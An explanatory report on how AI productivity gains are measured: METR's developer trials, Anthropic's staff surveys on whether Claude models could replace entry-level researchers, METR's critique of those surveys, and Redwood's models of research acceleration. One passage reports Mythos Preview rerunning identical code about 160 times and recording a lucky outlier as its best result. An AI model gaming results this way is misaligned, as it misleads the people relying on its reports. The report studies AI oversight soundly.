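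Developers also told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, favoring work that agents do well. This can make time savings a poor measure of value uplift, which is the worth of the work produced with AI divided by its worth without it. If an agent takes ten minutes to write documentation that would have taken a day, it saves nearly a day of work, but a developer who would never have spent that day on documentation gains only what the documentation is worth. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished code, or the number of tests it came with, depended on whether they had used AI. These problems could make AI look better or worse than it was. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably "a bad proxy" for AI's real effect on these developers' productivity.

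### Independent analyses of the released data

METR published the data, and a blogger used it to examine how much AI's effect varied between tasks and between developers. The more the effect varies, the more the missing tasks could change the estimate of AI's overall effect.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup across the whole sample, the same as the weighted average of METR's two groups. AI sped up tasks by 12 percent when developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that it would save them at least an hour, and by 5 percent otherwise. This fits the first trial's evidence that developers have some idea of where AI will help. It also fits METR's account of the selection, since developers would presumably have forecast even larger savings on the tasks they withheld.

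The gap between 5 and 12 percent is suggestive at best. TFD first tried using the forecast saving itself, got odd results, and then chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that higher cutoffs tended to produce bigger differences. The analysis includes no confidence intervals. A cutoff in minutes also selects for long tasks, because nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the gap could partly reflect how AI's effect depends on task length.

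To compare developers, TFD fitted a model that gives each of them an individual AI effect around a common average, which was 7 percent in this version. The largest individual speedup was 25 percent. Each developer's figure is imprecise because developers averaged about 14 tasks each, split between the two conditions. Models of this kind allow for that by pulling each estimate toward the average, so they tend to understate how much developers differ.

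TFD then tried a rough correction for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the sample. To account for the missing tasks, it averages the 6 percent effect with one 7 points higher, which gives 9.5 percent. To account for the missing developers, it makes the same adjustment to the 25 percent maximum, which gives 28.5 percent. The two results average 19 percent with these rounded figures, and TFD reports 20.

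TFD deliberately chose values that favor a large speedup and says that none is a best guess. The assumption that half of the developers would do as well as the best one in the sample is very generous. However, the correction models favorable tasks on those that developers were willing to submit, which may not resemble the job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The exercise shows that a true speedup of 20 percent would not be surprising, but it cannot rule out a much larger one.

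The estimated time saving also depends on the choice of average. In *Counting the Bandages*, an independent paper on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed the returning developers' results. METR's own method, which estimates the typical proportional change, gives the same 18 percent saving, while comparing total hours gives 25 percent. The larger figure is more useful to a manager who cares about total hours, and the smaller to someone interested in a typical task. Lijo counted nine returning developers where METR reported ten, and drew no further conclusions from such a small, selected group.

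Even without selection, a modest effect would have been hard to detect in the repeat trial. Lijo calculated that the first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only effects of about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent effect with equally variable data would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers, nearly 90 in all. The repeat trial was much larger than the first but still well below that size.

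### Misreadings of the 18 percent figure

*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR did not claim AI now makes developers 18 percent more productive, although some social media and blog posts presented the update as proof of this. The figure comes from ten developers, and its interval runs from a 38 percent time saving to a 9 percent slowdown. The 47 new developers saved an estimated 4 percent. The posts also confused time saved with productivity. Taking 18 percent less time would mean doing about 22 percent more work per hour, if everything else stayed the same.

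METR collected data on more than 800 tasks, and many developers continued to accept random assignment, so the same post goes too far the other way when it says that METR couldn't complete the experiment because developers won't work without AI. But those developers, and the tasks they submitted, were no longer representative.

*Vibe Coding*, the review of research on programming with AI, makes the opposite mistake. It says the update left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged," although the estimate had moved from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less. METR may have contributed to the confusion by writing "a speedup of -18%," where the minus sign means less time. A reader who lost track of the signs would see two nearly identical numbers. The review also applies METR's phrase "very weak evidence" to the results for new developers, but METR used it to describe the data as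 a whole as a guide to how much AI's benefit had grown since early 2025.

METR believed that the benefit had grown. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says the new data suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration," but calls the trial's method unreliable. These statements are compatible if the trial can show the direction of the change but not its size. But in the February post, METR based its belief about the direction on conversations with participants, and the first trial had discredited people's impressions of their own speed as evidence.

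The refusals don't show that AI made anyone faster, though they seem like stronger evidence because developers gave up paid work to keep using it. Most developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor, and some valued it for saving effort. One developer in the repeat trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A car is easier than walking even when traffic makes it no quicker, and developers might likewise refuse to give up AI because it saves effort.

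### Why better tools make the trial less sensitive

Suppose that, in the worked example above, developers get a new model they like much more. They now withhold 60 percent of their work instead of 40 percent, and AI cuts the time for that work to 0.3 of what it would take without AI. They still submit the tasks on which they expect little benefit, and AI cuts the time for those only to 0.95. The true saving has risen from 27 to 44 percent, but METR would again measure 5 percent. A company that relied on this estimate would conclude that the new model had made no difference.

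METR's trial runs short of work done without AI to compare against, first among the people and tasks for which AI matters most. METR expects this problem to get worse as models improve. A small measured effect is therefore weak evidence that no capability was missed. A large effect would be more informative, because METR would have found it despite losing many of the cases where AI helps most. Recording how many developers refuse, and how much of their work they withhold, would at least show when a low estimate deserves less trust.

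METR has since explored alternatives, including a trial in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, or further training an existing model. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the work that suited AI best, and they had less reason to refuse when both groups had a capable model. However, the pilot compares one model with another, so it cannot show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

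## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's job. The model did too well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short. METR reviewed the argument that spring and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the survey to be poor evidence of that.

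### The survey of August 2025

Anthropic had asked staff about their work with Claude before it used their answers to judge a threshold. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive because of it, compared with 28 percent of their work and a 20 percent gain a year earlier. They gave both years' figures at the same time, so the apparent growth depends on how well they remembered their productivity from the previous summer.

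Part of the reported gain came from work that nobody would otherwise have done, which staff estimated at 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work. Examples included data dashboards, tedious documentation and exploratory experiments. If an employee's output rises from 100 units to 150, 59 percent of the 150 involves Claude, and 27 percent of that is new, then about 24 of the 50 extra units are work the employee would have skipped. This calculation is rough because staff may have been thinking of hours rather than output. But it shows how a 50 percent gain in output could be a much smaller gain in value, unless some of the extra experiments turned out to be important.

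More than half of staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work, though some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking at all. In the transcripts, Claude worked with less supervision in August than in February. Its longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

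Anthropic listed several weaknesses in the survey. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post on internal Slack channels and 64 were among 207 people researchers contacted directly, so people with strong views about Claude were probably overrepresented. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude.

Anthropic also discussed METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. It suggested that its own staff might have learned to avoid this problem, because the tasks they kept for themselves resembled those that slowed METR's developers, such as work that depends on unwritten knowledge. But METR's developers were also free to do any task without AI and still used it where it saved no time.

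Anthropic published the results in December 2025, after it had released Opus 4.5. The respondents had been using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

### The rule for Opus 4.5

The survey for the Opus 4.5 system card was smaller but more demanding. Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and then estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

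Anthropic's rule was to treat the survey as ruling out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the participants believed the model had crossed the threshold, and the median estimated gain was 100 percent, or double the productivity. Two participants described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

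This rule was lenient, because Anthropic would still have ruled the capability out if eight of the 18 had said that the model could replace a junior researcher. The productivity result also depended on whether the company used the mean or the median. The mean gain was 220 percent, or 3.2 times the original productivity, which is above the threefold line. A few wild guesses can't move a median, but it also hides large, real gains that only a few people have made.

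Most participants said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code. Anthropic took this to mean that the software around the model contributed more to the productivity gain than the model did.

### What Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that improvements to scaffolding and tools could make Claude Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged the drawback that someone without much experience of a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

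The respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent. A 700 percent gain means eight times the original productivity. If only one person gave that estimate, the other 15 reported an average gain of about 115 percent, and that one answer raised the mean by about 37 percentage points.

The mean was lower than the 220 percent for Opus 4.5, while the median was the same. The lower mean doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less useful, because the earlier survey had concentrated on heavy users, and the change of sample could just as easily hide an improvement. The staff's direct comparisons are more informative because each person was comparing models on their own work. None of the 16 considered the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 larger than the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

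On the main question, 11 people answered that a replacement within three months was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting very small gains from using it. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

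The respondents agreed on many of the model's weaknesses. It could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, and it did not understand the organization's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs. It also missed simple solutions and had trouble revising its plans in response to new information. But several people thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, because it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some human help. They expected that supplying the missing context and tools would take significant effort.

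Their answers therefore depended on a forecast of what engineers could build in three months, and one of Anthropic's own tests showed how much a better scaffold, the software around the model, could matter. Opus 4.6 made a kernel, a small piece of performance-critical code, run 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours, and concluded that current tools were probably limiting the model's performance. Employees who had never used the experimental scaffold would have had trouble accounting for it in their answers.

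Anthropic described its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models could well cross that threshold in the near future. It set no numerical rule for Opus 4.6, but said that a model at AI R&D-4 should receive many affirmative answers across most or all of the company's technical areas. Applying the Opus 4.5 rule would have led to the same conclusion, because even the five initial affirmative answers were fewer than half of the 16, and the median boost was twofold.

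Anthropic also examined how staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence against full automation than opinions are, though Anthropic did not say how many it found.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had acknowledged its tests were saturated and then proceeded "on the basis of vibes." He argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the model has the ability or admit it needed better tests. Anthropic had built its tests to rule the ability out, so passing them did not show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. But Mowshowitz is right that the company had no better test ready.

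If the 16 employees were mistaken about AI R&D-4, Anthropic had already taken the main precautions for that threshold. Its policy at the time required a model that crossed AI R&D-4 to have the security standard that already applied to Opus 4.6, and required a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared that case, which it called a sabotage risk report, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. It had not taken the equivalent precautions for AI R&D-5, the higher threshold for dramatic acceleration, and had yet to work out the safeguards for it in detail.

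### METR's objections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, used the survey to support a broader claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research in any field was "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. Its summary of the survey stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but did not mention that five of them had first answered otherwise.

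METR began an official review in March, with access to the survey's questions and other confidential material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey cannot show that the dangerous capabilities are very unlikely.

One serious problem with the survey was that the lowest probability an employee could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen that option. Anthropic would then have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40 percent chance is far from very low. METR recommended adding an option such as a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

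METR also doubted that employees could judge such a question accurately. Its 2025 trial had shown that experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. METR was especially skeptical that people could estimate how much a model they had not used much would gain from better scaffolding. But the developers in that trial overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff had the same bias, their reluctance to call Opus 4.6 a replacement would be more convincing. METR objects that nobody has shown which way the staff err on this question.

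The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its title included "ASL 4," the stricter safety level at issue, and the survey opened with a statement that employees' answers were a main input to the decision. The heading above the most important question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." An employee could easily have read this as a hint about the expected answer. METR considered the wording a minor issue and did not object to telling people what the survey was for.

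It gave the same rating to Anthropic's decision to contact only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Anthropic had good reason to question contradictory answers, but corrections made this way can only lower the number of people who say yes.

Suppose that four of 16 employees think the model could do the job, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Then three of the four say yes, and so do three of the other 12. Contacting those six removes the three mistaken yes answers and leaves three, but nobody contacts the fourth person who thinks the model could do it, because that person answered no. Employees may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to select it on a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, and it found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

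METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" at first. According to METR's summary of the original review, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result after follow-up was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. METR rated the miscount as a significant issue.

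Anthropic's summary in the risk report also left out the word "modest," which the survey had used to describe the improvements to the scaffolding. The omission made the answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were, because someone might think that modest improvements would fall short but an ambitious effort would succeed. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and issued a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic had done so.

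METR's most far-reaching objection is that the survey's main question cannot detect a large speed-up in which people still choose the direction of the research, even if every employee answered correctly. In its risk report, Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to consider the risk low. The company was also tracking how quickly its models improved, which is a more relevant measure. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been steady for about a year.

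### What the absence of a "yes" can establish

Anthropic's count can be turned into a statistical limit on what its staff as a whole believed. Let p be the share of technical staff who would say that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. If the 16 respondents were a random sample and answered independently, the chance that none of them would say yes is:

(1 − p)^16

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

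p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

None of the 16 staff surveyed believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but this result is compatible with about one in six staff believing it. If more than 17 percent believed it, the chance of finding none in a sample of 16 would be less than 5 percent. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 19 percent.

The limit also depends on how we count the disputed answers. The table gives the one-sided 95 percent limit for each of four ways of counting them.

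| How the answers are counted | "Yes" answers | Upper limit on the share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final count | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who never directly answered | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting that person as a "yes" | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Leaving out the missing answer has little effect on the result, but the follow-up has a large one. Before the follow-up, the survey results were consistent with half of the technical staff thinking Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, now or within three months. Anthropic may well have been right that the five had misunderstood the question, but if five of 16 people misunderstood it, the other 11 answers deserve less confidence too.

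Anthropic would need 59 answers without a "yes" to bring the limit below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. The calculation assumes a random sample, but Anthropic chose its participants to cover certain roles. Colleagues also discuss models with each other and share the same tools, so their 16 answers provide less information than 16 independent answers would.

A larger survey would still measure employees' opinions of the model rather than the model itself. The 17 percent is a limit on the share of employees who hold a belief, not on the probability that the belief is true. If nobody at the company had yet built a scaffold that let the model work unsupervised for a week, hundreds of employees might all say that it could not do so and be wrong for the same reason. Surveying more people can reduce the error from choosing a few unrepresentative ones, but not an error that everyone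 shares.

### Why METR still agreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence, but it had other evidence by the time it finished its review.

Some of this evidence came from tests by METR, which had estimated time horizons for several Claude models and had early results for Opus 4.6 on another test, MirrorCode. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but even the top of the interval, 66 hours, is less than two working weeks, while an entry-level researcher has to work reliably for months. An estimate can therefore be evidence against a model replacing a researcher even if it is too imprecise to show how quickly the model is speeding up research.

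METR also relied on evidence from after the release. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any scientific field in which automation would be dangerous. If modest software improvements had been enough to make this possible, outside developers would have had the chance to make them. Anthropic had also sent METR an analysis of internal use, examples of the model's mistakes, and its scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. METR considered Anthropic's material meaningful additional evidence, but not enough without the evidence from outside the company.

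The lack of public reports is much stronger evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up. A laboratory whose researchers became three times as productive would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, and outsiders would see only that its next model arrived sooner. METR's ratings of Anthropic's claims reflect this difference. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to consider the risk low for now.

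METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, describe how long each had used the model, and word its questions neutrally. It also suggested measures that might give earlier warning, such as tracking the efficiency of algorithms over time or the money spent on different inputs to research.

METR sent its first list of disagreements to Anthropic on March 25 and published the review on May 8, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the pilot, but it allowed METR to publish the review without redactions. By then, the three-month period employees had been asked to forecast had ended, and Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

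## The claim that Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic staff four times as productive

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that technical staff using its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated they were about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. In the same system card, the company concluded that the model could not dramatically accelerate AI research. Both statements can be true, depending on what the staff meant by productivity and how much AI progress depends on their work. Anthropic published little about either, and it had not released the model to the public.

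### What Anthropic asked its staff

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the answers varied widely and that their geometric mean was "on the order of 4×." The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so a few very large answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. If one person reports a twofold gain and another an eightfold gain, the geometric mean is four and the ordinary average is five. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model, but it did not give the wording of the question or the number of respondents.

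METR later described the exercise as a 130-person poll on Slack. Anthropic gave more detail in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI's role in its own research. It had polled employees from its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to have been "somewhat lower." It thought that many respondents might not have considered the question carefully, and it cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still found the overall claim plausible.

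The poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, but staff already had capable models. In February, the median answer in Anthropic's smaller survey on Opus 4.6 was a doubling of productivity. If both figures are accurate, Mythos Preview doubled productivity again. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different respondents and may have worded the question differently.

Anthropic also ran a separate survey of 18 people on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50 percent chance after three months of work on its scaffolding. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up. This avoided the bias of questioning only the people who gave alarming answers, but left any misunderstandings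 uncorrected.

Anthropic did not base its conclusion mainly on either set of answers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The company supported this judgment with examples of the model's failures. One user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and found more after twice asking it to check its facts. In another case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favorable timing by chance, and recorded an outlier as its new best result.

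These failures are good evidence that the model could not work unsupervised, but much weaker evidence about how far it sped up people who were checking its work. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might greatly accelerate research through narrow abilities without replacing most researchers, but considered this unlikely by default. It reasoned that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic gain would need either very broad abilities or extreme ones in core areas, which staff would notice.

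### Why Anthropic did not count the gain as a doubling

Anthropic also had reason to look for acceleration because its capabilities index, AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, had begun to rise faster. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic used to mark the change in trend. The company therefore had to explain why neither the faster rise nor the poll meant that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress.

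Anthropic argued that a gain on individual tasks, such as the one reported in the poll, does not speed up research equally, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It combined the fourfold figure with its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated an overall speed-up of less than twofold. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold.

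Anthropic attributed the bend in the index to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would reveal how the advances worked. It gave external reviewers more information.

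Anthropic also pointed out that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the index could not show how much Mythos Preview would contribute to building its successors. This is correct but offers little reassurance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model would probably cause a larger one. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the interviews, which outsiders cannot check.

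Finally, Anthropic followed up several claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than staff first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic conceded that its focus on positive claims introduced some selection bias. The most impressive claims will tend to look smaller once checked, and checking only those misses contributions that nobody noticed. Still, enthusiastic first impressions of the model were too high, which is a reason to doubt the poll as well.

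### What a literal fourfold gain would imply

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considered what would follow if the poll's figure were literally true. It defined a strict version of the claim, called serial labor acceleration. Under this definition, Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. The speedup would have to apply to all their work, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

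If Redwood believed this, its median estimate for an "Automated Coder" would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and its estimate for AI that matches people at AI research would fall from five years to 2.5. Nearly all of the change would come from concluding that today's models are further along than Redwood had thought, and very little from expecting faster research to bring the next models sooner. A sound measurement of a fourfold gain would therefore be evidence that models were more capable than observers had realized, even if the pace of progress had barely changed.

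But Redwood considered a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Its own low-confidence estimate was about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering. It suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would also give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Redwood lists other things that a respondent might have meant by a fourfold gain:

- Anthropic would need four times as many similar employees to do without AI. This is worth much less than making the existing staff four times as fast.
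- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Last week's work may include tasks that nobody would have done by hand.
- AI does most of the work, measured for example by its share of the code. If AI does 90 percent of the work, the gain can be far less than tenfold.

A reader replying to Redwood Research objected that the last two definitions ignore how AI changes the work a company chooses to do, and that Redwood's preferred definition has a milder version of the same problem. Writing code by hand would still take a lot of time for people working four times as fast without AI, so they would write less code than ordinary people with AI and do more of other work. To answer the poll question, employees have to compare the value of two different kinds of week, and it seems unlikely that many did so for a Slack poll.

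Redwood's main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed too little. The poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview accelerated research, and Anthropic had explained neither what it asked nor how much it trusted the answers. Redwood would prefer a survey of employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they were not a representative sample. They would be less likely to misread the question, but they may also have stronger opinions about the answer.

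### From a faster task to faster progress

Getting from one employee's experience to the speed of AI progress takes several steps, and the gain usually shrinks at each one. The first loss occurs within the employee's own job. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/4 hours, so the speed-up for the whole job is:

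1 / ((1 − s) + s/4)

If AI makes half of an employee's work four times as fast, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. If it does the same for 80 percent of the work, the job goes 2.5 times as fast. Even an AI that did half of the work instantly would only double the employee's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has seen it across the company, where human review became a bottleneck once staff started producing much more code.

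In this formula, s is the share of time that the work took before AI, which is easy to confuse with its share now. When s is 0.8, a fourfold gain shrinks the AI-assisted work to half of the new, shorter week. An employee who used that half as s would calculate a speed-up of 1.6 instead of 2.5. A worse mistake is to report the fourfold gain on the AI-assisted tasks as the gain for the whole job. People who have just received a better model may be especially prone to this, if they think of the work it has transformed before they notice the tasks that now slow them down.

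The next step is from researchers' work to better algorithms. Redwood uses a formula in which research depends on both labor and computing power:

P = L^0.55 × C^0.45

P is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is the serial labor acceleration, and C is the computing power available for experiments, each as a multiple of its original value. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. If labor is four times as fast and computing power stays fixed, C is 1 and P is 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

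Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.15 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, which Redwood puts at 1.75.

Redwood is unsure of the exponent on labor and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies Redwood's method to the two examples above and to a literal fourfold gain, with computing power fixed.

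| Speed-up of the whole job | Overall AI progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (half of the work sped up fourfold) | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 2.5 (80 percent sped up fourfold) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (all of the work sped up fourfold) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

The rate of progress doubles only if the fourfold gain is literal and the exponent is the highest one. If staff were reporting their gains on tasks that suit AI, Anthropic's conclusion that the overall speed-up was below two seems to hold on Redwood's assumptions. If they meant their gains across the whole job, the conclusion depends on an exponent that Anthropic has not published.

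Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold gain is harder to defend. In Redwood's model, the labor acceleration needed to double progress is 2.5^(1/a), where a is the exponent on labor. The required acceleration is 5.3 with an exponent of 0.55, 3.7 with 0.7 and 21 with 0.3. A requirement of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.25, lower than any value Redwood considers plausible. Redwood estimates that the requirement would be around eight under another public model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

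Anthropic may think that computing power is a much tighter bottleneck than Redwood does. Redwood expects its formula to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, which excludes a fortyfold gain. Redwood also suggests, more charitably, that the poll mostly captured a general impression and that Anthropic meant progress might double once the same poll returned an answer of 40. In that case, the poll's fourfold answer could not be used in the calculation as a measured quantity either.

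The size of the requirement determines how much warning a company would have. If the staff were four times as productive, their productivity would have to rise by another third to reach Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration if the requirement were 5.3, but tenfold if it were 40.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to estimate that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by the second quarter of 2026 (Kwa 2026). His estimate is between Redwood's and the poll's. He published it as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. He also applied Redwood's exponent of 0.55, but only to research, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. On that basis, progress doubles at a labor acceleration of about 3.5 instead of 5.3.

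Kwa was not reassured by a speed-up just short of two, because computing power is growing too. If it triples every year, it multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year, even with no change in labor. He calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while labor acceleration reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast by the time AI alone had doubled its pace. Anthropic deliberately excludes the effect of computing power from its threshold, so the time available to check each model could shrink a great deal before the company crossed that threshold.

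### Speed uplift and value uplift

The calculations above assume the reported gain is a gain in useful work. But a person can honestly report a large speed uplift even when their value uplift, the gain in what their work is worth, is small.

METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while the other 36 hours of work are unchanged. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 3.9. If the website is worth only as much as four hours of the academic's ordinary work, the value uplift is 1, which means no gain. If it is worth twice that, the value uplift is 1.1.

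Anthropic describes a similar case. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic says the engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, and presents it as work that would not otherwise have been done. The reduction in errors may have been valuable, but it was not necessarily worth four years of an engineer's time. Kwa describes smaller cases at METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

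Speed can also understate value. AI may let someone take on a more important task than they could before, and a comparison of hours on last month's tasks would miss this. METR still expects speed to exceed value in most cases, because people shift toward tasks that AI has made quicker.

Anthropic's poll partly allowed for this shift by asking about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway. However, such a project can still gain extra dashboards and analyses. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because of AI, and so overestimate their gains.

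### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both kinds of uplift. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for an average of 12 years and using agentic coding tools for seven months. The median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast.

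METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. It asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to two.

The survey gives the fourfold claim some support. Most of the respondents did not work for a company that sells AI models, and their median speed estimate was not far below that of Anthropic's staff, who had a stronger model. Large reported gains are therefore not just a product of enthusiasm inside one company. But when METR asked the same people how much AI had increased the value of their work, their estimates were at least a third lower than for speed. If AI doubled the value of the work of Anthropic's staff,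 Redwood's method with an exponent of 0.55 would put overall progress at only about 1.3 times its speed without AI.

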